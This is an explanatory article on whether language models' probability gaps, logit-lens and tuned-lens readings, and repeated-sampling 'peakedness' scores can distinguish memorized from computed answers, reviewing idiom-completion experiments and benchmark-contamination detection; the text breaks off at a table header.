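# Output confidence margins as evidence of memorized versus computed answers

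## What the probability gap and the logit lens measure

A large language model writes an answer one piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and then picking one. Some researchers use these probabilities as evidence of whether the model recalled an answer from its training data. They infer that it did when one answer gets far more probability than any other, or is already the most probable in the early stages of the model's processing. The inference matters most for test scores, because a model trained on the test questions can do well on them and still fail on new ones.

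A model could reach the same answer to "What is 7 times 24?", 168, in at least two ways. It could reproduce the line "7 × 24 = 168", which probably appears many times in training text because 168 is also the number of hours in a week. It could also multiply 7 by 20 and 7 by 4, then add 140 and 28.

A *memorized answer* is one the model gives because that particular question and answer, or that string, was in its training data. A *computed answer* is one the model derives internally from intermediate results, using a procedure that also works on inputs it never saw. If a model gets 7 times 24 right but most other products of that size wrong, there is little reason to think it is using such a procedure.

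A model can combine memorization and computation. It may recall "7 × 4 = 28" as a stored fact and use it as one step of a calculation. Under these definitions, 168 is still a computed answer, because the model put it together from parts and did not need to have memorized the whole equation. A model may also recall and compute the same answer at once, in which case the answer has no single origin.

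### From logits to a gap

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a list of 50,257. For each next token the model produces one raw score per entry on the list, the *logit*. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

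The *probability gap*, or confidence margin, is the probability of the top answer minus that of the runner-up. The *logit gap* is the same subtraction on the raw scores. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so the sum drops out of their ratio, and the logit gap equals the logarithm of that ratio:

$$z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Suppose a model gives 168 a probability of 0.90 and the next most likely answer, 164, a probability of 0.05. The probability gap is 0.85. The ratio of the two probabilities is 18, so the logit gap is ln 18, or about 2.9.

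A third quantity, *entropy*, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole list: $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the spread widens. These measures often change together, but not always, as some invented cases show.

| Top answer | Runner-up | Remaining probability | Probability gap | Logit gap | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
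| 0.90 | 0.05 | 5 tokens at 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 50 tokens at 0.001 | 0.85 | 2.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.54 | 0.03 | 43 tokens at 0.01 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.42 |
| 0.999 | 0.0005 | 5 tokens at 0.0001 | 0.9985 | 7.6 | 0.01 |

The logit gap is the same in the first three rows, although in the third row the probability is split almost evenly between the top answer and all the others combined. In the last row the probability gap is close to its maximum of 1, while the logit gap has no maximum and keeps growing. A finding about "confidence" can therefore depend on which measure the researchers chose.

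The gap also depends on tokenization. Some models treat 168 as one token, while others write it digit by digit, with a separate gap at each digit. In the second case, a large gap on the first digit is weak evidence of whether the answer was memorized or computed, because a rough estimate that the product is between 100 and 199 is enough to determine the "1".

### Reading the middle layers

The gap describes only the end of the process. To see how a prediction forms, researchers look inside. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of *layers*. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, the activations (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers). Each layer computes a change and adds it to the list:

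$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state entering layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer adds to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$ to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary.

Ordinarily this output step happens once, at the top of the stack. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2 as well and called the method the *logit lens*:

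$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the rescaling step. The lens produces a full set of logits for every layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. In GPT-2, the very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the prediction often came close to the final one well before the last layer. Applied to 7 times 24, the lens would show at which layer 168 first ranks highest and how large its gap is there.

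Such a reading is valid only if the middle state is already in the format that the output step expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models internally, calls this assumption a critical limitation. Training doesn't enforce that format, because it rewards a model for a good final output, and a middle layer can hold its information in any form that later layers can use. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricted its logit lens analysis to the last ten layers.

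Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, measured the logit lens's distortion by comparing the average probability it gives each token with the average from the model's final layer. In the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of the very small Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

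Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, inserts a small correction before the output step:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer $\ell$ has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$, which translate from that layer's format into the last layer's. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train only these translators, minimizing the KL divergence between the lens output and the model's final distribution. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

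The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so a reading of 168 at layer 10 means that a simple transformation of the state at that layer predicts the eventual answer well. The model may still need further computation to reach that answer. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model by erasing directions in the activations of Pythia 410M at its 18th layer. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). This is good evidence for ordinary text, which they tested, but less direct evidence for arithmetic.

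With either lens, readings from early layers are the least reliable, because the format there differs most from the final one and the most processing remains. The two lenses can also give opposite results. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top predictions in early layers were mostly very common tokens under the tuned lens, but mostly tokens outside the thousand most common under the logit lens. They attribute the logit lens result to a failure to decode those layers.

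*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-specialists, notes that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model depends on may never show up as a top token. One of nostalgebraist's examples shows the second problem. GPT-2 correctly completed a passage that used the word "plasma" once and then repeated the same phrasing. Under the lens, "plasma" appeared only in the very last layers, even though the model must have carried some record of the word up to that point. In experiments on arithmetic, the logit lens also lags behind the model's processing.

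Several further tools recur in this research.

*Prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. If 168 leads at layer 12, falls behind 164 at layer 15 and leads again from layer 20 to the end, the prediction depth is 20. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines a more recent measure, *settling depth*, which compares whole distributions instead of top tokens. It is the first layer whose distribution is close enough to the final one. The distribution does not have to stay close afterwards, so the settling depth could be 12 in the same example.

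A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the partial product 28, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues caution that probes can rely on features that have no bearing on the model's performance.

*Activation patching* replaces a layer's activations with those from another input to see whether the output changes. If activations from "7 times 25" change the answer to "7 times 24" into 175, they contained the information that determines the answer. Unlike lenses and probes, patching intervenes in the model's computation, so it can support causal claims.

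### Two claims about recall

The first claim, that a large gap indicates recall, comes mostly from work on *contamination*, the presence of test questions or variants of them in training data. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) reasons that language offers many ways to say nearly the same thing, so a model's outputs should vary between samples, and outputs that barely vary suggest memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) states that a memorizing model assigns a very high probability to the correct continuation.

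Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) make the fullest argument in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*. They reason that a prediction a model derives from context and general knowledge of the language always has plausible alternatives. For example, "To get there fast, you can take this" could continue with "route", "train" or "advice". But an idiom such as "crying over spilt milk" has one correct ending, which nobody could derive from the meanings of the words.

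The argument is persuasive for idioms, but it does not apply to arithmetic. "7 times 24" also has exactly one correct ending, and a flawless calculator would give that ending a probability of 1. The gap is large in both cases because the question has only one answer, so the gap can't be used to tell whether the model stored that answer or worked it out.

*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting contamination, uses the gap to define memorization. A sequence counts as memorized if, in some context, its average log-probability per token exceeds one threshold and its total log-probability exceeds that of every alternative by a second threshold. (The first threshold is printed as a positive number, which no log-probability can reach; presumably they mean a negative number close to zero.) For one-token answers, the second condition is a minimum logit gap. If a model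 calculated 168 with great confidence, that answer would meet both conditions, so a definition of this kind cannot help distinguish recall from calculation. He and colleagues say that they are defining a behaviour of the model, not a fact about its training data.

The second claim is that early confidence indicates recall. He et al. report "earlier commitment" across the layers on contaminated questions and a more gradual build-up on clean ones. Haviv et al. conclude from their idiom data that models retrieve memorized information in the early layers. A plausible explanation is that a model could fetch a stored line in a few steps, while a calculation first needs partial results that each take layers to produce.

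A prediction may also settle early and with a large logit gap because the input is easy. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced the term "prediction depth" in a study of image classifiers, and measured it by comparing an image's activations at each layer with those of the training images. Predictions settled early for clear, typical images and late for confusing ones. Predictions that settled early also tended to have larger logit gaps, with a correlation of −0.70 between prediction depth and gap size across the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The networks had not trained on these images, so recall of the particular picture cannot explain the pattern.

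Baldock and colleagues also gave 40% of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorize because nothing in the image supports them. The early layers still grouped these images with their true classes, and the false labels became dominant only in the later layers. The memorized answers therefore settled late, the reverse of what the second claim predicts. This rules out early settling as a general sign of memorization in neural networks, but it does not refute the claim for text, because language models differ greatly from image classifiers.

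The evidence on ease is more ambiguous for language models. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia 12B on several multiple-choice tasks and found that it had reached its final answer earlier in training on questions with a small prediction depth. This could be because those questions are simple or because the training data often repeats their answers.

Chen and colleagues treat late settling as a sign of more computation. In their example answer, function words such as "and" settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" appeared in earlier layers once the model had already written it. Copying from the preceding text may explain this, and such copying is another source of early confidence that involves no memory of training data. But this is a single example, and in the "plasma" case copying appeared in late layers.

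The layer at which a typical token settles also varies between models. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) followed generation in six open models and found that tokens settle late in most of them. A layer that is early for one model may be typical for another, so a cut-off for "early" needs a baseline from the same model.

### How much a large gap should change an estimate

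Suppose that every recalled answer came with a large gap. That alone would not make the gap a useful sign, because computed answers might come with one just as often. Bayes' rule shows how the two rates combine:

$$P(\text{recall} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{recall})\,P(\text{recall})}{P(\text{gap} \mid \text{recall})\,P(\text{recall}) + P(\text{gap} \mid \text{computed})\,P(\text{computed})}$$

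In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 300 are recalled and 700 are computed, and 90% of the recalled answers (270) show a large gap. If 80% of the computed answers (560) also show one, then 270 of the 830 answers with a large gap are recalled, or about 0.33. The share among all answers is 0.30, so a large gap is almost no evidence that an answer was recalled. If only 10% of the computed answers (70) show a large gap, the recalled share of large-gap answers rises to 270 out of 340, or about 0.79.

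The rate among recalled answers was 90% both times, so the difference came from the rate among computed answers. Researchers cannot estimate that rate by testing memorized material alone. They also need answers that the model demonstrably computed, on questions about as easy as the memorized ones and with as few acceptable answers. Comparing idioms with open-ended prose does not meet that condition.

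The result also depends on the starting estimate of how likely an answer is to be recalled. With the more favourable rates, where 90% of recalled answers and 10% of computed answers show a large gap, a large gap raises a starting estimate of 5% to only about 32%. A higher starting estimate is reasonable for an equation as common as 7 × 24 = 168, but it should be close to zero for the product of two arbitrary six-digit numbers, however large the gap is.

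The same calculation applies to early settling. A sign that is nine times as common among recalled answers as among computed ones multiplies the odds of recall by 9. Two such signs would multiply the odds by 81 if they occurred independently within each group of answers. The correlation that Baldock and colleagues found makes that independence doubtful. If early settling and a large gap always occurred together, observing the second sign after the first would not change the odds any further.

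## Idiom completion in GPT-2 and BERT

The best-known evidence that models retrieve memorized text in their early layers comes from the idiom experiments of Haviv and colleagues. Earlier researchers had identified memorized text by its effect on a model, for example by checking whether accuracy was higher on passages from the training data, so the list of memorized text changed with every model and training run. Haviv and colleagues wanted a fixed set of phrases that any model could complete only from memory.

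### Phrases that a model can only recall

They call all the words of a phrase but the last the *prompt*, and the last word the *target*. A phrase qualifies if it meets two criteria:

1. **Single target.** The target is the only correct continuation, whatever text surrounds the prompt.
2. **Irreducible prompt.** The target is the only correct continuation only if the whole prompt is there. If someone changes or removes part of it, other endings become possible.

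The second criterion excludes phrases such as "it's raining cats and dogs". "Dogs" is the only correct ending, but a model that had never seen the phrase might still guess it because "cats" and "dogs" are closely related. Haviv and colleagues argue that when a model correctly completes a phrase that meets both criteria, it very probably recalled the ending.

The two criteria also admit the prompt "7 times 24 equals", because neither excludes an ending that the model could work out. A correct answer therefore implies recall only if the prompt meets both criteria and the model has no way to derive the ending from it.

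To build their dataset, the researchers collected idioms from three existing datasets and a language-teaching website, then discarded 55.7% of them. Most of the discarded idioms had fewer than four words, such as "break a leg", where "break a" could just as well lead to "window" or "promise". They also gave fragments of each prompt to four language models and dropped the idiom if at least three of the models could predict the target from a fragment, which removed "go back to the drawing board". A last filter dropped idioms whose target was very similar in meaning to a word in the prompt, leaving 814 idioms.

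The researchers tested two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word. Of the 814 idioms, GPT-2 medium completed 364 correctly, GPT-2 large 392, BERT base 230 and BERT large 305. For each model, the researchers labelled the correct completions "memorized" and the others "non-memorized". They acknowledge that the "non-memorized" label is uncertain, because a model may have stored a phrase and still complete it wrongly. They also used a third set of short Wikipedia passages, similar in length to the idioms, and assumed that the models had not memorized these passages.

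### Rank improves before probability

The researchers then applied the model's output step to every layer, as in the logit lens. At each layer, they recorded the probability and rank of the word that the model eventually predicted, even when that word completed the idiom incorrectly. A token's *rank* is its position when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable, starting at 0.

In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the average rank of the recalled words improved from about 3,000 to nearly 0 over the first 20 layers. Their average probability stayed below 0.1 during these layers and then rose steeply. Haviv and colleagues call the first phase *candidate promotion* and the second *confidence boosting*. The recalled words ended with an average probability above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for wrong completions and Wikipedia text. In those two comparison sets, the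 phases were less pronounced and often overlapped.

The researchers measured the probability of the top word, not the gap between it and the runner-up, but the averages set limits on that gap. If the top word has a probability of 0.6, the runner-up has at most 0.4, so the gap is at least 0.2. If the top word has a probability of only 0.2, the gap is at most 0.2. Recalled idioms therefore had larger gaps on average, as the first of the two claims about recall predicts.

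The experiment gives much less support to the second claim, that early confidence indicates recall. GPT-2 large gave the recalled word a low probability until more than halfway through its layers. At layer 15, the word would typically have ranked near the top but had a probability below 0.1. Its rank improved before its probability did, but this was only loosely "early", since the improvement took 20 of the 36 layers.

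Recalled words also started at a worse average rank than the comparison words, at about 6,000 versus 3,000 in GPT-2 medium and about 3,000 versus 1,500 in GPT-2 large. This may be because the idioms end in rarer words, since common words can rank high in early layers whether or not the model is recalling anything. But word frequency correlated only weakly with first-layer rank (between −0.22 and 0.15, depending on the model).

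Haviv and colleagues propose a different explanation. Early layers detect local patterns such as common word pairs, which are often enough to predict the next word of ordinary text, whereas an idiom requires the model to process the whole phrase. If they are right, recall starts later than prediction from local patterns, so a candidate that leads in the early layers is a doubtful sign of recall.

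These average starting ranks may be misleading, because a few very large values can dominate an average. The researchers sorted the idioms that GPT-2 medium had recalled into seven groups by the similarity of their curves, and one group with a low initial rank contained 55% of them. So the average of 6,000 describes a minority of the idioms better than the majority. The starting ranks also come from the first layers, where the logit lens is least reliable.

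An average rank near 0 does not give the prediction depth either. If half the words are at rank 0 and half at rank 2, the average is 1, but half the predictions have not reached rank 0.

### Separating correct from wrong completions

To check how well these curves distinguish the two groups of idioms, Haviv and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each model to predict whether an idiom was in the "memorized" group. Its input was a word's probability at every layer, its rank at every layer, or both. The test sets contained equal numbers from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

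| Model | Probability at all layers | Rank at all layers | Probability at last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 84.6% | 63.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 large | 84.0% | 59.5% | 83.3% |
| BERT base | 84.2% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| BERT large | 77.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |

The researchers' main accuracy range, 77–85%, comes from the classifiers that used hidden-layer probabilities. Classifiers that used rank alone did far worse, and adding rank to the probabilities slightly lowered accuracy in all four models. The researchers conjecture that ranks carry little meaningful information. Rank's poor results weaken the practical case for an early sign of memorization, because rank was the only measure that changed much in the early layers.

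Most of the classifiers' success came from the final probability. In GPT-2 large, adding the other 35 layers raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, well within the variation between test runs. In the other models, the gain was between 3.4 and 6.5 points, so their middle layers may hold some additional information.

However, the classifiers learned to separate correct completions from wrong ones. This would be possible with any model that tends to be more confident when it is right, whether it recalls its answers or computes them. A similar classifier might separate correct from incorrect products in a model that calculates every product and has memorized none. The 84% accuracy on idioms therefore does not measure how well the same curves would separate recall from computation.

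### Switching off parts of a layer

The rank and probability curves describe only the model's activations. Haviv and colleagues also intervened in GPT-2 medium to see which layers the recalled endings depended on.

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The output of the feed-forward part is a weighted sum:

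$$\text{FFN}^\ell(h^\ell) = \sum_{j=1}^{d_m} m_j^\ell\, v_j^\ell$$

The vectors $v_j^\ell$ are fixed after training, while the weights $m_j^\ell$ depend on the input. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 terms $m_j^\ell v_j^\ell$ per layer. Each can be read as a small update that makes some group of tokens, such as past-tense verbs, more likely.

The researchers took 100 idioms that the model had completed correctly and set some weights to zero in up to three consecutive layers at a time. In one version they removed the 10 largest terms in each layer, and in the other they removed all the other terms.

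Removing all but the 10 largest terms in the first layer changed the prediction for every idiom. The effect shrank sharply over the first 10 layers and more slowly after that. In layers 2 to 4, the correct word fell by 60 places on average. From layer 11 onward, it generally still ranked first, although its probability fell by up to 33%. Removing the 10 largest terms instead had a comparably destructive effect only in the first layer.

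This intervention gives better evidence than the curves do that the early layers are necessary for completing idioms. It does not show that they are especially important for recall, because the researchers intervened only on recalled idioms. Removing 4,086 of a layer's 4,096 terms would probably disrupt many ordinary predictions too, and damage to an early layer affects the input to every layer after it. The same intervention on Wikipedia text would have shown whether idioms are more sensitive to it. The importance of early layers also does not extend to every kind of memorized answer, since memorized wrong sums can depend on later layers.

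The experiment also left the attention part of each layer in place. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, found that some attention heads, the separate units within that part, affect how a model interprets an idiom. Removing one of these heads at the idiom's words made the figurative reading less likely and the literal reading more likely.

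Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, states the early-layer conclusion more strongly, citing the 2022 experiments among the evidence that models store idioms in the weights of their early layers. His own experiments with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, measured how similar activations were rather than where idioms are stored. By layer 4, the activations after "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy" had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction) of about 0.6. For altered phrases such as "a slice of cake", it stayed below about 0.45.

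Gomes tested eight idioms and found that their figurative meaning formed within layers 0 to 5. But the model received each idiom in full, so it did not have to predict the last word. A model could represent the meaning of "a piece of cake" early and still need many more layers to predict "cake" after "a piece of". Gomes's results are therefore compatible with the original finding about prediction, but they do not replicate it.

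### Recalled facts and the number of correct endings

Haviv and colleagues repeated the lens analysis on factual statements, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French". They started from a dataset that leaves out easily guessed facts and kept 17,855 statements. GPT-2 medium completed 786 of them correctly, which the researchers counted as memorized.

The two phases appeared again. The word's probability began to rise quickly at around layer 16 of 24, once the word had reached a low rank. In the last two layers, however, the average probability for recalled facts dropped from 0.62 to 0.21, about the same as the final probability for the wrongly completed idioms and the Wikipedia text.

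The researchers' explanation is that many of the statements had several acceptable endings, although the dataset listed only one. A sentence that begins "She was born in" could continue with a town, a country or a year. Of the 100 statements they checked, 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five tokens. This accounts for a low final probability, but not for the much higher probability two layers earlier. The logit lens may have exaggerated the model's confidence at that layer.

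The researchers concede that a correct answer to such a question is weaker evidence of recall than a correct idiom, because factual statements do not meet their two criteria. But if most of the 786 answers were recalled, a memorized answer can come with as little confidence as ordinary text, and a small gap is poor evidence against recall.

The number of acceptable endings affects computed answers in the same way. Suppose a model can reliably work out which numbers are prime. If it is asked for a prime between 24 and 30, the only correct answer is 29, and the gap could be close to 1. If it is asked for a prime between 20 and 30, both 23 and 29 are correct, and the gap is 0 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The model's method and competence are the same in both cases, so the gap differs only because the number of correct answers does.

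Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this effect directly in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. They wrote 12,000 questions of the form "Name one X that satisfies Y", on subjects such as award winners, rivers and types of number. Each question had one, two, four or six correct answers. In several subjects, they varied that number by widening a range, such as a span of years, while keeping the wording the same.

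These are their results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta:

| Correct answers per question | Accuracy | Confidence from answer probability | Agreement between repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 77.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 76.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 73.0% | 40.2% |
| 6 | 61.7% | 71.0% | 35.9% |

When there were more correct answers, the model was right more often but less confident. Wang and colleagues call this a *probability mass split*, because the model divides its probability among the correct answers. Agreement between samples fell by 15.4 percentage points in the 70-billion-parameter model but by only 5.6 in the 8-billion-parameter version. They attribute the difference to the larger model's broader knowledge, which gives it more correct answers to alternate between.

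The effect on answer probability was under 7 percentage points, while the idiom experiments found a difference of at least 40 points. The number of possible endings could still be the main cause for the Wikipedia passages, since ordinary prose can often continue in far more than six ways. Haviv and colleagues suggest this explanation. For wrongly completed idioms, they suggest instead that the model has not memorized the ending and so has no strong candidate.

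Both explanations are plausible, but neither comparison set contained correct, computed answers to questions with a single right value. The difference between 0.6 and 0.2 therefore gives no estimate of how often a computed answer has a large gap.

### The late jump in 20 newer models

GPT-2 and BERT are small and old by current standards. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) examined memorization in 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*. They chose families with public training data (Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo) so they could take test passages from the text each model had trained on.

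The researchers gave each model 32 tokens from a training passage and let it generate the next 32, always choosing the most probable token. A passage counted as memorized if all 32 generated tokens matched the original, and as unmemorized if none did. They then used the logit lens to follow the token probabilities through the layers.

In both groups, the probability rose gradually through the early layers and jumped in the later ones. Chen, Han and Miyao conclude that the late jump is mainly a general feature of how models produce output. Hu's finding that tokens settle late in most models also suggests this. However, memorized tokens often had a probability more than 0.5 higher in the later layers, and they became highly predictable well before the last layer.

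The steep late rise in the confidence-boosting phase of the idiom experiments cannot by itself identify recall if unmemorized text also produces one. In GPT-2 and BERT, the rise was much larger for recalled idioms, but the recalled words also ended with about three times the probability, so their probability had further to rise.

The difference in height has the same weakness as the idiom comparison. The memorized group contains only passages the model continued correctly, and the unmemorized group contains only passages where it missed every token. Code and other structured text made up 75.1% of the memorized passages in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 39.8% in the largest OLMo 2 model. Strict syntax leaves few possible next tokens, so some of the high probabilities may also come from the format.

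A model can match its training text exactly without memorizing it. If a training file lists the numbers from 1 to 100, a model could continue the list perfectly by counting. The passage would meet the researchers' definition of memorized even though the model computed the continuation.

Chen, Han and Miyao propose that recall has two stages. In their account, the early layers establish the features needed to reproduce the passage, and the later layers turn those features into output probabilities. Haviv and colleagues had already placed retrieval in the early layers and the growth of confidence in the later ones. But Chen, Han and Miyao hypothesize that the second stage is common to all text, so only the first could be a mark of recall.

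The logit lens cannot confirm that first stage, because probabilities were low in the early layers for both groups. Two other experiments support it. In one, the researchers added random noise to the activations at the first layer and measured how far each later layer returned to its normal state. The later layers recovered in both groups, but less completely for memorized passages, which suggests that exact recall is more sensitive to disturbance. The experiment does not show where the memory is stored, because the noise was always added at the first layer.

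In the other experiment, they disabled attention heads one at a time and counted how many tokens of a memorized passage changed. In Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, most of the heads that mattered across many types of text were in the early and middle layers. As in the idiom interventions, all the test passages were memorized, so the result does not show whether the same heads matter as much for other predictions.

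The pattern also varied between model families. The number of important heads declined steadily after the early-middle layers in Pythia, while OLMo 2 had another group in its middle and later layers. Models of different sizes within a family had similar patterns, and StarCoder, trained only on code, differed most from the rest. Even if recall generally involves early preparation, researchers would have to identify the layers involved separately for each family.

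## Repeated sampling on leaked test questions

The experiments on idioms and training passages required access to a model's probabilities or layers, but users of a commercial model may see only its text output. In *Generalization or Memorization*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues therefore proposed detecting leaked test questions by asking a model the same question many times and measuring how much its answers vary. They call the method Contamination Detection via output Distribution (CDD).

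### From random samples to a peakedness score

How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. The software divides every logit by the temperature $t$ before it applies softmax:

$$p_i(t) = \frac{e^{z_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/t}}$$

A temperature below 1 gives the most likely tokens a larger share of the probability. At temperature 0 the model always picks the top token, which researchers call *greedy* decoding.

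To test one question, Dong and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They generate one greedy answer.
2. They generate 50 random answers at a temperature of 0.8.
3. They count the *edit distance* between each random answer and the greedy one, using at most 100 tokens of each. This is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other.
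4. They calculate *peakedness*, the share of random answers that nearly match the greedy one.
5. They flag the question as leaked if its peakedness exceeds a threshold.

The formula for peakedness is

$$\text{Peak}(M; x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{ED}(s_i, s_0) \le \alpha\, l\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x$ the question, $s_0$ the greedy answer, $s_i$ a random answer, $n$ the number of random answers and $l$ the length of the longest one. The bracket equals 1 if the edit distance is within the limit and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so two answers of 100 tokens match if they differ by at most five edits. Answers shorter than 20 tokens must match exactly, because 5% of their length is less than one token.

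The default threshold is 0.01. One match among 50 samples gives a peakedness of 0.02, so a single match is enough to flag a question.

The comparison uses the greedy answer instead of the published solution because the training data may contain a variant, such as a translation or a different correct solution. A model that had memorized the variant would repeat it.

Dong and colleagues use a calculation to support their premise that memorization makes outputs nearly identical. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.95, the chance that a new sample repeats the answer exactly is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. They conclude that a model that keeps producing the same long text has most likely memorized it. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 0.95. At 0.999 per token, which is plausible for text in a rigid format, the chance of an exact repeat is about 0.90.

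*A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) provides some independent support. The researchers gave Pythia models the start of passages from the training data and measured entropy at each token, averaged over 10,000 sentences. Entropy was lower when the model reproduced a passage exactly than when it got every token wrong. When the model began generating text, entropy rose sharply for unmemorized passages and fell for memorized ones.

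Lower entropy should make repeated samples more alike, as the premise requires. However, entropy was already lower in the opening text the researchers supplied. The memorized passages may have been more predictable to begin with. Entropy also fell as model size increased, so a cut-off that suits one model may not suit another.

### Tests on larger models

Dong and colleagues tested the method on four models with about 7 billion parameters. They contaminated the models themselves by fine-tuning them (training them further) on test questions from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They trained the models on the leaked questions up to 20 times, and used reworded versions for some models.

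The researchers compared peakedness with several other methods, two of which use the model's probabilities for an existing text. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected the text is to the model on average:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

$T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and an unusually low value counts as evidence that the model trained on the text. *Min-k% Prob* averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, for example the lowest 20%. The rationale is that training on a text leads a model to assign higher probabilities even to its unusual words.

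Across 2,224 cases, peakedness correctly classified items as leaked or unseen 71.5% of the time on code and 70.6% on maths, compared with 51.3% and 49.7% for perplexity and 56.3% and 52.7% for Min-k% Prob. Part of this difference came from the choice of threshold. On maths, perplexity ranked a leaked item above an unseen one about 70% of the time, even though its yes-or-no classifications were no better than guessing. Peakedness ranked them correctly about 85% of the time.

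The researchers also tested two versions of ChatGPT, whose training data is not public. They flagged a problem only if more than 20% of the samples matched exactly.

| Problems | Flagged, older version | Flagged, newer version | Solved, older version | Solved, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 23.8% | 41.5% | 61.3% | 72.5% |
| HumanEval, reworked | 9.8% | 11.0% | 43.0% | 46.8% |
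| New problems from a programming site | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT had probably been trained on HumanEval. But the flagged share fell along with the share of problems solved, so difficulty could explain some of the pattern, because a model that cannot solve a problem has no reliable solution to repeat. The reworked set was meant to address this objection, but changing the function signatures and translating the instructions into German, French and Chinese may have made the problems harder.

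### A controlled test with known exposure

Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested peakedness on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using GSM8K, HumanEval and the MATH competition problems. For GSM8K and MATH, Sela chose 300 problems for ordinary training, 100 to leak and 100 to keep unseen. For HumanEval, which is smaller, the numbers were 100, 32 and 32. The leaked problems appeared with their solutions one, five or ten times in the training file. The models usually went through that file three times, so a problem with ten copies would come up 30 times.

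Sela also varied how much of the model could change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product the software adds to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The *rank* is the width of these thin matrices. In Pythia 410M, Sela trained 786,000 parameters at rank 8 and 25.2 million at rank 256, compared with 405.3 million in full fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues had also used LoRA, but on much larger models.

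For each detection method, Sela chose the threshold that best separated leaked from unseen problems in the test itself. Nobody can do this when the exposure is unknown, so the threshold must then come from other text. The accuracies for Pythia 410M after three passes are therefore best cases. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fine-tuning | Copies | GSM8K: peakedness | GSM8K: perplexity | HumanEval: peakedness | HumanEval: perplexity | MATH: peakedness | MATH: perplexity |
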